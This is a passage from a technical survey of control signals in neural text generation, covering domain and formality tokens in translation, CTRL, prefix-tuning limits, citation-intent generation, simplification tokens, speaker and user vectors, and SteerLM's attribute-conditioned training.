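| Two steps, by way of English | 30.9 |
| Separate model trained on this pair | 31.5 |
| Four-pair model with a little extra training on this pair | 31.8 |

This resembles the test in which Ficler and Goldberg removed every sentence that was both personal and about the plot. The model can combine two things it learned separately, but the output is worse, and it gets worse the more the two things differ. Direct translation from Spanish to Japanese scored 9.1, compared with 18.0 when translating through English. Models are also most likely to ignore the language token on untrained pairs like this one.

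### One token, or a mark on every word?

Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, compared a single domain token with a domain signal on every word, using 4.3 million English–French sentence pairs from six domains. One model received a domain token at the end of each English sentence. Another received the domain as a few extra numbers joined to the embedding of every English word. A third had no domain signal.

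| Test domain | No signal | Token | Signal on every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 53.81 | 53.76 | 54.56 |
| Literature | 29.81 | 29.96 | 30.73 |
| Medical | 41.83 | 42.02 | 42.51 |
| News | 33.83 | 34.47 | 34.61 |
| Parliamentary | 37.53 | 37.13 | 37.79 |
| Tourism | 37.46 | 37.72 | 38.30 |

Placing a token before the input raised BLEU by 0.13 on average, but lowered it in two of the six domains. Attaching the signal to every word instead raised BLEU by 0.71, with gains in all six domains.

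The attention formula suggests a reason. If every word carries the same signal, each value vector contains the same extra part, u. The weights add up to one, so the average contains the whole of u, however long the sentence is and wherever the attention goes. A single token contributes only α · v_c. (For the recurrent encoder that Kobus and colleagues used, this is only approximately true, because its hidden states mix neighbouring words before attention begins.)

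A signal that is always fully present suits an attribute like domain, which affects word choice throughout a sentence. Without the signal, the model translated "administered by your doctor" with a phrase that means "on your doctor's agenda", as if the text came from a parliament. With it, the model wrote "effectuées", which is right for injections. Politeness depends on only a few words, so the token's selectivity should help more there.

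The differences are small, though, and Kobus and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Harrison and colleagues made a similar comparison for personality in restaurant descriptions and found almost no difference between a token and a vector on each input item.

A wrong domain label lowered translation quality far more than a missing one. When Kobus and colleagues translated IT sentences with the wrong label, BLEU fell by 10 to 14 points. Confusing related domains had little effect, with BLEU falling by 0.8 for news labelled as parliamentary and 0.4 for the reverse. Users don't have to know the domain, because labels from a classifier that recognised it in 83 to 98% of sentences preserved most of the gain.

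Schioppa and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions*, gave two further reasons to replace tokens with vectors. With tokens, a continuous attribute such as length must be divided into ranges, and little is known about how several tokens interfere with each other. They added a weighted sum of vectors, one per attribute, to the model's internal representations, so that a user could adjust each attribute gradually. They tested length, politeness and how closely the translation follows the source's word order, and reported better control than with tokens.

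Control tokens interfere with each other partly because the attention formula divides a fixed total of weight among tokens, so a larger weight on one leaves less for the others. Vectors added to a hidden state don't compete in this way, although later layers can still mix their effects.

### CTRL

The source sentence determines most of a translation model's output. CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues built in 2019, generated text with much less guidance from its input. It had 1.63 billion parameters and 48 layers with 16 attention heads each, and was trained on about 140 gigabytes of text.

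Keskar and colleagues took their control codes from the origin of each text, so nobody had to label the texts by hand. Wikipedia, books and individual Reddit forums each had a code. Product reviews had a code followed by their star rating, and web pages had their address as the code. Knowing a text's origin makes its vocabulary, subject and layout much easier to predict, especially at the start, when the model has no other text to go by. Using the code therefore lowered the prediction loss considerably.

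The model continued the opening "A knife" with a frightening scene under the code for horror stories and with a satisfied customer's comment under the code for reviews. Web addresses allowed finer control because they often contain a date and a headline. A user could invent the address of a nonexistent article, and the model would write one to match.

The same probabilities also work in the other direction. By Bayes' rule,

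P(c | text) ∝ P(text | c) · P(c)

so one can compute how probable a given text is under each code and rank the codes. Keskar and colleagues suggested using this to find out which parts of the training data a text most resembles. The ranking shows a correlation and can't establish where a text came from.

### Learned prefixes

Training a model like CTRL from scratch is expensive, but a learned prefix can add a control signal to an already trained model without changing its parameters. Developers put a few vectors in front of the input and train only those vectors, which don't have to match any word in the vocabulary.

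In *soft prompting*, the trained vectors enter the network where word embeddings do, and the frozen layers process them like words. In *prefix-tuning*, developers train separate vectors for every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) found that performance dropped significantly when only the embedding layer was trained. Longer prefixes helped up to about 200 positions for summarising articles and ten for turning tables into sentences, after which performance fell slightly. When training data was scarce, starting from the hidden states of real words instead of random numbers helped a lot.

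An ordinary learned prefix is the same for every input, so it can make a model summarise but can't switch it between styles. In *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, Clive, Cao and Rei (2021) trained a general prefix for the task and another for each attribute value. For each example, they combined the general prefix with the one that matched the example's label. This is conditional training in which only the prefixes are trained. On some tasks that turn structured data into text, they reported better results than from training the whole model.

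### What a prefix can't do to a frozen model

A token placed before the input can do less when the model's weights are frozen. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analyzed this limit for prompts and learned prefixes. In a frozen attention layer, a prefix of length one can only scale down the attention to all content tokens by the same factor and add a bias in a fixed direction. A longer prefix provides one direction per position. In practice, they found that attention was distributed over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so most of this extra flexibility went unused.

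They tested the consequences on small models that sorted sequences of ten digits. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort in ascending order and got 91% of sequences entirely right. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Training all its parameters gave 85% accuracy, whereas training only a prefix gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't reverse that order.

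A second model had learned four tasks during training: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. With no indication of which task was wanted, it did each about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix was enough to select any of the four, with 90 to 98% accuracy. The model already had all the necessary attention heads, so the bias from the prefix only had to change which task it chose.

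Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of ten vectors produced sequences that were both sorted and increased by one, with 93% accuracy, although the model had never seen that combination. But no prefix could make the model replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, a task on which accuracy was 1%. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain this failure. In a four-layer model, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains small corrections to the weight matrices, reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

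These limits matter much less for a token that was present during training. The formula is the same, and within a single head the token still can't reorder the content. But conditional training adjusts the query, key and value matrices together with the token's embedding. If developers had trained the sorting model on both orders, with a token for each, it could have developed heads for both. The token would then only have had to select between them, much as the prefix did in the four-task model.

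Petrov and colleagues also proved that the effect of a prefix depends heavily on the model. They constructed a transformer (a network built from attention layers, like nearly all current language models) in which a single trained vector can specify any response to each possible one-token input. That model works like a lookup table, with all the answers stored in the vector. Ordinary training doesn't produce such models, but the construction shows that a single position can hold a great deal of information if the weights can use it.

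Most attributes resemble the four tasks more than the counting problem. A frozen translation model trained on enough German can already write both "Sie" and "du", so a prefix only has to make one more likely than the other. The limits matter when an attribute requires something the model has never learned to do.

### Does the limit hold in large models?

Petrov and colleagues mostly used toy problems, and said it was still unclear how far their results apply to large models. Their proof also covers only a single layer. With a second layer, attention there can change too, because the bias from the first layer changes the hidden states that the second receives. In their analysis of two layers, the attention score between two positions gains a part that depends only on the first position and a part that depends only on the second, while the part that depends on both together is only scaled.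 So a prefix can make some words more prominent for every position, but it can't directly give the second layer a new rule for which words belong together, which training the matrices can do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured attention in large models and found that prefixes changed it considerably. They concluded that Petrov and colleagues had identified the wrong cause for the poor results of prefix-tuning on modern models. The measurement doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts such changes from the second layer on. The two groups disagree about which limit matters most. Wang and colleagues blame the trade-off in α, where a prefix that is long compared with the input crowds out the input, but a prefix has little effect when the input is long.

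Their remedy takes the prefix out of the average. The head computes its normal output, and a trained matrix M adds a second term that depends on the query:

content average + φ(q_i) M

where φ is a fixed function applied to the query. Nothing has to shrink to make room for the new term. They compared the method with a 32-vector prefix and with LoRA on three classification benchmarks, with one training example per class (accuracy in percent):

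| Benchmark and model | Prefix | LoRA | Term outside the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, Llama 2 7B | 5.6 | 36.2 | 45.2 |
| DBpedia, Llama 2 7B | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 |
| BigBench, Llama 2 7B | 21.3 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| GoEmotions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.3 |
| DBpedia, Qwen 2.5 3B | 82.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 |
| BigBench, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.0 | 61.4 | 76.6 |

The prefix performed worst every time. But Wang and colleagues both moved the signal out of the average and replaced a handful of vectors with a more flexible matrix, so the gain doesn't show how much the trade-off in α alone hurts performance. The tests also measure learning to classify from very few examples, and a prefix that does badly on them might still be able to make a text more formal.

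Other results, which seem to point the opposite way, show what a prefix can do when the model has suitable weights. Petrov and colleagues later showed, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proved that there is a finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. These results don't show that a prefix can get an arbitrary function out of whatever model a developer has.

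*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) illustrates the gap with a simple experiment. The model had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias by estimating each coin's bias from the flips so far. The new task used only two kinds of coin. A learned prefix improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. One explanation is that the prefix acts like a record of earlier flips. Such a record can shift the model's estimate towards one particular bias, but it can't limit the possibilities to exactly two biases. Training the weights is more flexible because it can change how the model updates its estimate.

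Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts made of ordinary tokens in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They proved that, for any transformer with fixed weights, a prompt's effect on the prediction at output position i shrinks roughly in proportion to the prompt's length divided by i. A short prompt therefore hardly changes the average loss per token if the output is long enough. They also proved that if the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same probability to a given answer for any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token.

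Both results also apply to models trained with control tokens, since their weights are also fixed during use. A single token may still control a long text, however. Yu and colleagues compare predictions with and without the prompt after the same preceding output, which isolates the prompt's direct effect. By the third page of a formal German letter, the earlier instances of "Sie" lead the model to continue formally, whether or not the token still has much direct effect. The theorems also describe only limits, so they don't establish whether the effect becomes negligible after a hundred tokens or a million.

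### Where to put the token

Sennrich et al. and Kobus et al. put their tokens at the end of the source sentence, while Johnson et al. put theirs at the start. None of them compared the two positions. The choice probably mattered little in the first two systems, because their encoders read the sentence in both directions and every word's hidden state could reflect the token at either end.

In a model without a separate encoder, each position takes in only what comes before it. A token placed before the input can therefore affect how the model processes the whole input, while one placed between the input and the output affects only the output. Li and Liang tested trained vectors in both places and found that those before the input worked better.

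A later position has one theoretical advantage. A token after the input has hidden states that depend on the input, so from the second layer on, its value vector can differ from text to text. The proof by Petrov and colleagues therefore doesn't necessarily extend to prompts and soft prompts at the end, and they left it open whether these are more expressive. (It does extend to vectors trained separately for every layer, because those stay fixed wherever they stand.)

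See and colleagues mention a variant that uses the label as the decoder's start symbol, so the encoder doesn't receive it. A recurrent decoder then receives the label only once, as it would if the label were part of its starting state, while a transformer decoder can attend to it at every step. Since the encoder's output doesn't depend on the label, a program can encode the source sentence once and use the same hidden states for both a formal and an informal translation.

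The last option is to repeat the token before every segment, such as a sentence or paragraph. If the token's attention score is 3 higher than the other tokens' scores, it gets 17% of the attention among 100 others, but only 2% among 1,000. Ten copies among 1,000 others get 17% together. Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for prompts whose length stays in proportion to the output. They show that in some transformers, though not necessarily all, such prompts avoid the problems of both very short and very long ones. Kobus and colleagues repeated their signal as often as possible by attaching it to every word. This doesn't make the text longer, because the signal is part of the embeddings.

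## How are these signals used to set intent and style?

Control signals can specify a text's intent, such as comparing two results, or its style, such as being short or using common words. They work well when the attribute shows in a few typical phrases or when a program can count it. There is much less evidence that they work for an intent that readers have to infer, such as criticism, partly because the classifiers that check the output often can't recognise it.

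### Citation intent

Scientists cite papers for different reasons. SciCite, a public dataset of about 11,000 citations, sorts them into three intents. *Background* citations give context, *method* citations say that the authors used something from the cited paper, and *result comparison* citations compare findings. Jung, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Controllable Citation Text Generation*, trained two pretrained encoder-decoder models, BART and T5, on this dataset. The input was

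[intent; abstract of the citing paper; abstract of the cited paper]

and the target was the sentence that the human authors had written. In some versions, the title of the citing paper replaced its abstract.

One of their examples is a paper about how sounds direct visual attention in three-dimensional space, which cites an earlier study of attention and depth. Changing only the intent produced three different sentences:

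| Requested intent | Core of the generated sentence |
|---|---|
| Background | "attentional selection in depth depends on the perceptual load" |
| Method | "We used the orthogonal spatial cueing paradigm" |
| Result comparison | "Our findings are consistent with previous studies" |

All three sentences have the right form, but the method sentence may well be false. The orthogonal paradigm appears in the abstract of the citing paper but not in that of the cited one, so the sentence may attribute to the earlier study a method that study didn't use. A request for "method" assumes that the citing paper took something from the cited one, and the model generates a matching sentence whether or not that is true. Human raters found that 70 to 78% of the generated sentences expressed the relationship between the two papers correctly, compared with 81% of the human-written ones.

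A classifier found the requested intent in 88% of BART's sentences and in 78 to 83% of T5's. More than half of the test citations were background, so a model that ignored the signal and always wrote background sentences would have scored about 53%. Graduate students who rated a small sample found the requested intent less often, in 60 to 74% of the generated sentences, but they found it in only 67% of the human-written ones. Jung and colleagues suggest that the signal leads the model to write the most typical sentence for each intent, while people express it in more varied ways. The students' task was also slightly different, because they judged whether each sentence belonged in the introduction, the methods or the results.

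In *Towards Generating Citation Sentences for Multiple References with Intent Control*, Wu, Shieh and colleagues (2021) measured how intent tokens affect generated citation sentences. They collected about 61,000 examples, 4,189 of which cite several papers in a row. Their T5-based model encodes each cited paper separately, with an intent token at the front, so that each paper can have its own intent. The decoder attends to all the encoded papers. According to a classifier, 86.4% of the sentences had the intended intent with the tokens and 70.1% had it without them, so the abstracts alone evidently reveal the intent in many cases. Adding the tokens raised BLEU only from 15.9 to 17.1.

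Most of the intent labels in this dataset came from a classifier that was right about 84% of the time on SciCite. If the same classifier graded the output, as the description suggests, the model was marked correct when it reproduced the classifier's mistakes. An accuracy of 86% therefore doesn't mean that a human reader would agree with the intent label in 86% of cases.

### What keywords add

Gu and Hahnloser (2024), in *Controllable Citation Sentence Generation with Language Models*, let authors specify up to two keywords as well as the intent. They trained on 233,616 citations from computer science papers. Their template starts with the titles and abstracts of both papers and the text before the citation. The intent and the keywords come next, right before the sentence to be written. The training loss covers these signals too:

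log P(a, y | x) = log P(a | x) + log P(y | x, a)

where a stands for the intent and keywords, x for the rest of the input and y for the citation sentence. The model therefore learns to suggest an intent and keywords by itself, and a user can accept or replace them.

To find out how much each signal contributes, Gu and Hahnloser compared sentences written with the model's own suggestions to sentences written with the correct signals. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores:

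| Model | Own suggestions | Correct intent | Correct intent and keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 27.4 | 27.9 | 32.3 |
| LLaMa 7B | 30.2 | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| Galactica 6.7B | 30.6 | 30.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted only | 23.0 | 23.9 | 29.1 |

The correct intent added less than one ROUGE point, while the keywords added between four and seven. One reason intent had so little effect is that the trained models already predicted it correctly about two-thirds of the time, so the label added information only in the remaining third. ROUGE also misses much of what an intent changes, since phrases such as "We used" and "Our findings agree with" differ in only a few words.

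The keywords, by contrast, have an advantage in ROUGE scores because they come from the human sentence. In a sentence of 30 words, two keywords of two words each can add 13 points to ROUGE-1 if the model would otherwise have missed them. In one example, the passage contrasts two families of learning algorithms. Without any instructions, the best model defined each family. When the intent was "result", it wrote that one family converges faster than the other, as the human authors had. Adding the keyword "policy iteration-based algorithms" barely changed this claim but raised ROUGE-L from 35 to 50.

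Keywords are still useful to an author who knows which terms should appear. Galactica's sentences contained about 82% of the requested keyword text. But the higher ROUGE score is mostly evidence that the model includes the keywords it is given, and much weaker evidence that it writes better citations.

The 2024 study *Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs* replaced the fixed labels with free-text descriptions of a citation paragraph's intent. A language model generated each description from the paragraph itself, which again risks revealing the answer. The descriptions shared fewer single words with the paragraphs than the abstracts did, but about as many two- and three-word sequences. According to the study, the descriptions were not enough to reconstruct the paragraphs.

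Writers might also want to point to a specific sentence in the cited paper, which Gu and Hahnloser propose as a further control signal. Jung and colleagues propose the same for paragraphs. The obstacle is that no large training dataset matched citation sentences to the passages they draw on.

Gu and Hahnloser also tried to strengthen control with reinforcement learning, which trained the model to favor generated sentences with high scores for intent, keywords, fluency and ROUGE. For Galactica 6.7B, this raised the share of requested keyword text from 81.5% to 83.3%. The classifier's average probability for the requested intent stayed at 0.67, even though intent was part of the reward. In a smaller version of Galactica, that probability rose from 0.70 to 0.73.

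### Can a classifier recognise criticism?

Some intents are easy to detect. A question normally ends in a question mark, which a program can count, and "we used" identifies a method citation almost as clearly. Criticism is harder to detect because authors often express it politely or spread it over several sentences. For example, one paper on text compression cites three examples of methods that offer "greater efficiency", which sounds like praise, but the next sentence begins with "However" and explains what is wrong with these methods.

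The classifier that Gu and Hahnloser used for labelling, grading and reward receives only the citation sentence, so it would probably miss this case. It also has no label for criticism. SciCite's scheme classes both "our results confirm theirs" and "our results contradict theirs" as result comparisons.

Older schemes did make the distinction. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026), which tested GPT-5 on citation analysis, used Chubin and Moitra's 1975 categories. Two of the six are for rejection, one for papers the citing author considers partly wrong and one for those considered completely wrong. Wu and colleagues also split result comparisons into "supportive" and "not supportive", but reported accuracy only for all intents together. If "not supportive" citations made up 2% of the test data, a model that failed on all of them would lose only two points of accuracy.

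More detailed labels are also harder to assign. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify citations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 86.8 on SciCite's three intents but 68.5 on a dataset with six. The second dataset is also much smaller, with 2,000 citations, so the number of categories may not be the only reason for the lower score. Even its six categories put comparisons and contrasts under one label.

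*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning, based on the citing sentence and its neighbours. On 90 sentences, the model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 73% of the time. It found 80% of the citations that the annotators considered contrasting, but they classified a third of the citations it labelled contrasting as something else. "Contrasting" is also broader than criticism, since it includes any competing method that a paper improves on.

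Current classifiers can therefore detect disagreement well enough to compare large groups of sentences, but not well enough to be sure about a single one. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison by removing the citation sentences from 1,746 papers published in 2025 and having six language models, including GPT-5.1, fill the gaps without being told the intent. The models' replacements for contrasting sentences were also contrasting only 35 to 51% of the time. In one case, the original sentence stated that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind (understanding what others think), but GPT-5.1 wrote that such abilities can emerge in these models and cited a different paper.

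Some of this is unavoidable, because a model can't know that an author wanted to object. But the overall share of contrasting citations also fell, from 19% to between 11 and 17%. In a smaller test with GPT-5.1, neither more context nor a web search brought the share closer to the human level. Human annotators saw the same shift in GPT-5.1's sentences, so it wasn't just an error by the automatic judge.

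An intent signal should be most useful here, since the models' default differs from what authors write. Liu and colleagues didn't test one, but they did ask each model to label the intent of its own sentence. The answers suggest that a requested intent and a perceived one can differ considerably. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 75% of its citations as supporting, while the judge labeled only 38% that way.

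### Length and difficulty in simplified text

Style is often easier to measure than intent. In *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019) trained a model, ACCESS, on 296,402 sentence pairs from the ordinary and the Simple English Wikipedia. They prefixed each source sentence with tokens for the simplified version's length, similarity to the source, word rarity and grammatical complexity. Each token represents a ratio between the two sentences, in steps of 0.05.

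One source sentence is "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching," and its simplification is "He teaches in London." The first has 71 characters and the second 22, counting the spaces around punctuation, so the length token is 0.3. A user who wanted a more cautious edit could ask for 0.95, and the model should then keep nearly everything and replace a few words.

In training, the length token's value comes from the human simplification, so it gives the model information about the answer. The model only has to learn to cut as much as the token specifies, not to decide how much to cut from a given sentence. When someone uses the model, there is no human simplification to measure, so the user or the developers have to guess the length ratio.

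Martin and colleagues chose the values that worked best on a validation set, 0.95 for length and 0.75 for both similarity and word rarity, and used them for every sentence. They left out the fourth token. The model scored 41.87 on SARI, which measures how closely the words a system adds, keeps and deletes match those that human simplifiers add, keep and delete. The best earlier result was 40.45.

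These values suit the test better than they suit any particular reader. The people who wrote the validation and test simplifications were told to preserve as much of the meaning as possible, and their sentences averaged 93% of the original length, while the ratios in the training data varied widely. The developers could use the tokens to match the habits of this one group of writers, which is an advantage over a model without tokens. But a language learner or a person with aphasia may need different values, and there may be no validation set for choosing them.

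A fixed ratio also doesn't suit every sentence. Cutting 20% from a wordy sentence may improve it, but cutting 20% from "He teaches in London" would probably remove the city. Users can also ask for impossible combinations, such as 30% of the length with 90% similarity. Four tokens with 40 values each give 2.56 million combinations, far too many to try.

One solution is to predict the values for each sentence. *Controlling Pre-trained Language Models for Grade-Specific Text Simplification* (2023) requires only a school grade from the user. A separate model then estimates the token values from the source text, its grade level and the requested grade. This is easier for the user, but the estimate can still be wrong. Suppose human editors leave half the sentences of a certain kind unchanged and cut the other half to 50% of their length. A predictor that minimises the squared error will predict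 75% for all of them, even though no editor cut a sentence to that length.

A major benefit of measuring the tokens on the target is that the training pairs don't all have to be good simplifications. *MUSS* (2020) trained with ACCESS-type tokens on automatically collected paraphrases, without any labelled simplifications. Some paraphrases are shorter or use more common words than the original and others don't, and the tokens record the difference. When generating text, developers can request the values typical of simple text.

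### Summaries and translations

The guess is less of a problem in summarisation, because users often know what length they want. A news app may have room for 75 characters, as in the headline experiments by Kikuchi and colleagues. Martin and colleagues mention a 2017 system by Fan and colleagues that used tokens to set the length of a summary, imitate a particular news source, or focus on a named person or organisation. Wu and colleagues describe a 2020 system in which a control token determines whether a scientific paper is turned into its title or a summary of 15 to 25 words.

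In translation, users usually know whether they want formal or informal wording, so the system doesn't have to guess which formality token to use. Choosing a quality token is even simpler because everyone wants the best translation. Developers score the translations in the training data, label each with its score, and always request the highest score when the model translates. The risk is that the model also learns to associate the top label with other traits that high-scoring translations share, such as being short.

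Larger models don't automatically follow formality requests. The Llama model that Scholz and colleagues trained on more translations largely stopped following them, probably because nothing in the training pairs depended on such requests.

### Do such signals still help current models?

Current language models can simplify a text when a user asks them to, so a control signal has less to add. *SimpCue* (Tareh, Saggion and Bott, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on 194 sentences in Catalan, Spanish and Italian. Experts had noted what made each sentence difficult, such as technical terms, passive constructions or unclear pronouns. One prompt only asked for a simplification, a second added the experts' notes, and a third added notes predicted by a small classifier.

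The predicted notes gave the best overall scores on all four automatic measures, but the gains over the plain prompt were small. The experts' notes brought no consistent improvement. If the model had used the notes to find specific problems in each sentence, the experts' notes should have helped at least as much as the predicted ones. Perhaps the predicted notes, which for two of the languages always listed a fixed number of problems, mainly served as a general reminder of what makes text hard to read. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since there were only 40 Italian and 46 Spanish test sentences.

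Tareh and colleagues wrote the notes as ordinary text in the prompt and didn't train the model on them. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would respond to tokens learned through conditional training.

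## How are they used to follow a user's preferences?

A control signal can represent a particular user or specify the scores a response should get, such as high helpfulness and no toxicity. Vectors for individual users save a lot of memory but lose details. In *Latent Personal Memory* (2026), Das, Amballa and colleagues gave a language model each user's history as a set of vectors, and it answered 48% of questions about the users correctly. With the whole history as text, it answered 53% correctly but needed 64 times as much memory to hold the input. Score labels shift the output in the requested direction, but the shift can be small, and properties that usually accompany the requested one shift too.

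### A vector for each speaker

Early neural chat models gave contradictory answers. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) describes one that, when asked where it lived, answered Los Angeles, Madrid or England depending on the wording of the question. It was trained on Twitter conversations between many people and gave whichever answer was most likely across all of them.

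Li and colleagues therefore trained a model with a control vector for each of 74,003 Twitter users. At every step, the decoder received

[h_{t−1}; w_t; v_i]

where h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, w_t the embedding of the previous word and v_i the vector for speaker i. Nobody labelled the users by age, country or anything else. Training simply adjusted each vector until it helped predict that person's replies.

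People who write similar replies end up with similar vectors, so the model can use one person's replies to fill gaps in what it has seen of another. Suppose two users both sound British, and one once answered "in the UK" when asked where he lived. The model then becomes more likely to give the same answer for the other user, even if nobody ever asked her.

The speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2 and raised BLEU from 0.92 to 1.12. (BLEU is low here because a tweet has many good replies and the test data contains only one.) Human judges also compared answers to related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in. Leaving out ties, they found the model with speaker vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases. They rated it clearly more consistent in only 6.1% of cases, and the plain model in 1.6%.

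A speaker vector has a constant effect on the generated text. It can make "England" more likely than "Texas", but it doesn't ensure that two answers are consistent. For example, one simulated user lived in Jakarta, came from England, and had studied both business and psychology.

Li and colleagues' second model combined the speaker's vector with that of the person addressed, and was trained on the scripts of two television comedies. It sometimes put the right name into a reply, as in "Of course, I love you, Emily." But its perplexity was 25.0, only slightly lower than the 25.4 reached with the speaker's vector alone. *Dialogue History Matters!*, a 2021 study of a chatbot that selects existing replies instead of writing them, found that speaker vectors also brought little benefit there for the extra memory and computation.

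### From a user's history to a prefix

The 2016 design works only for people in the training data, each of whom had taken part in at least 60 conversations. Later methods compute the vector from a person's history, so they also work for people outside the training data. A small trained network, called an *adapter*, converts this vector into one or more vectors of the same length as a word embedding. These go before the prompt as a learned prefix, and the language model can stay frozen.

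The methods differ mainly in how they summarise the history. *UQABench* (2025) describes two ways to compress many embeddings of a user's past behaviour into a few prefix vectors: averaging them, or using a small attention network. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), all users share the prefix vectors p_1 to p_m, and each user has a list of numbers z_u that scales them:

[z_{u,1} p_1; z_{u,2} p_2; … ; z_{u,m} p_m]

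Persona-Plug (2025) gives more weight to past texts that are relevant to the current question, so the same user gets a different vector for each question. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) encodes how a user differs from other users. It also keeps the user's reviews in the prompt as text so the model can pick up their writing style.

Cho and Cheong (2026) found in *Personality Latents* that an encoder alone did no better than a standard statistical compression of the same data. They therefore gave each person in the training data a list of 128 numbers, which an adapter turned into 24 prefix vectors for a frozen 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They adjusted each person's numbers directly until the model predicted that person's posts well. Meanwhile, an encoder learned to predict the numbers from the posts, so that it could later do the same for new people.

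Training on the prediction loss alone might have produced one general-purpose prefix for everybody, so Cho and Cheong added a second loss. It penalises the model unless it predicts a person's posts better with their own vector than with someone else's, by a fixed margin.

### Do vectors beat the history as text?

The simplest alternative is to put the user's history into the prompt. A template in *CARD* (2026) has a summary of the user, then the past texts that a keyword search ranks as most relevant, and then the task.

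Cho and Cheong compared both approaches on 360 people who were not in the training data. The model answered everyday questions as each person, for example about a plan cancelled at the last minute. A separate scorer, trained on posts by real people, then estimated the person's personality from the answers. For two of the three datasets, the measure is AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For the third, PANDORA, it is the correlation with the person's real scores.

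| What the model received | MBTI types (AUC) | Essays (AUC) | PANDORA (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's vector, refined | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.135 |
| Person's vector, from the encoder only | 0.649 | 0.579 | 0.204 |
| Persona-Plug vector | 0.661 | 0.561 | 0.203 |
| Written summary of the person's posts | 0.620 | 0.545 | 0.077 |
| Five of the person's posts | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Another person's vector | 0.499 | 0.473 | 0.032 |

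Using another person's vector gave results close to guessing (last row), which shows that the vectors carry information about the individual. But the refined vector has a large advantage only for MBTI, which sorts people into 16 types. On Essays, it scored about the same as a prompt containing five posts. The comparison also favours the vectors, because the encoder could use up to 32 posts, while the prompt had only five.

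Das and colleagues made a stricter comparison, in which the prompt could contain the entire history. They gave each user a set of memory vectors and trained them to predict that user's past conversations. When a question arrives, a shared network computes attention over these vectors and produces a prefix that fits the question. With Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy in percent was:

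| What the model received | PersonaMem | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history as text | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| Retrieved passages as text | 44.5 | 51.4 |
| Prefix computed for each question | 48.2 | 33.3 |
| Fixed prefix for each user | 31.2 | 31.9 |

PersonaMem mostly tests what users prefer and how their preferences have changed. LoCoMo's questions are about the content of long conversations, and vectors do badly on them because compression loses exact facts. Vectors also did worse on factual recall within PersonaMem, scoring 35.6% against 46.6% for the full text, but they nearly matched the full text on questions about why a user's preference had changed (80.8% against 81.8%).

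Vectors have an advantage when the history is very long. In a version of PersonaMem with 128,000 tokens per user instead of 32,000, accuracy with the full text fell 14.5% below accuracy with vectors. Vectors also cut the response time from 3.8 to 0.9 seconds in the shorter version. A stronger model might handle a long history better, so the length at which vectors become more accurate than text probably depends on the model.

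### Users with little or no history

Cho and Cheong's encoder needs a single pass over some of a new user's writing. An optional refinement adjusts the 128 numbers for about 30 seconds to better predict that writing. This step made a large difference in the MBTI test, where the vector did slightly worse than Persona-Plug without it. Das and colleagues' memory vectors always require training on the new user's history.

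None of this helps if the user has written nothing, because the encoder has no input. The system can then only use an average vector or the model's ordinary behaviour. Experience with other users may not fill the gap. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) tested a frozen model on users who were not in the training data and found that the meta-learning did not transfer to them, even though each had a profile of past choices. New users can still state what they want.

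### Asking for scores

*One Model for All* (2026) points out that ordinary training on human feedback optimises a model for one average preference, which the developers choose. Some users prefer short answers to thorough ones, and developers can't train a separate model for each user. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to train one model that receives the user's preference as an input. The preference is a list of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity, and training maximises the weighted sum of the scores for these qualities.

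An older approach states the wanted scores themselves. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, did this in four steps at the chip company NVIDIA:

1. They trained a scorer on 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had rated each response for quality, helpfulness, humour, toxicity, creativity, violence and inappropriateness. The scorer receives a prompt and a response and writes a level from 0 to 9 for each attribute.
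2. The scorer then labelled these conversations again, along with about 349,000 others that had no such ratings.
3. They trained a 43-billion-parameter model to write each response given the prompt and the levels. This is conditional training with several labels at once.
4. The model wrote new responses to requests for the highest quality. The scorer rated them, and the model trained on them with the levels they had actually received. A failed attempt at quality 9 thus became a correct example of, say, quality 6.

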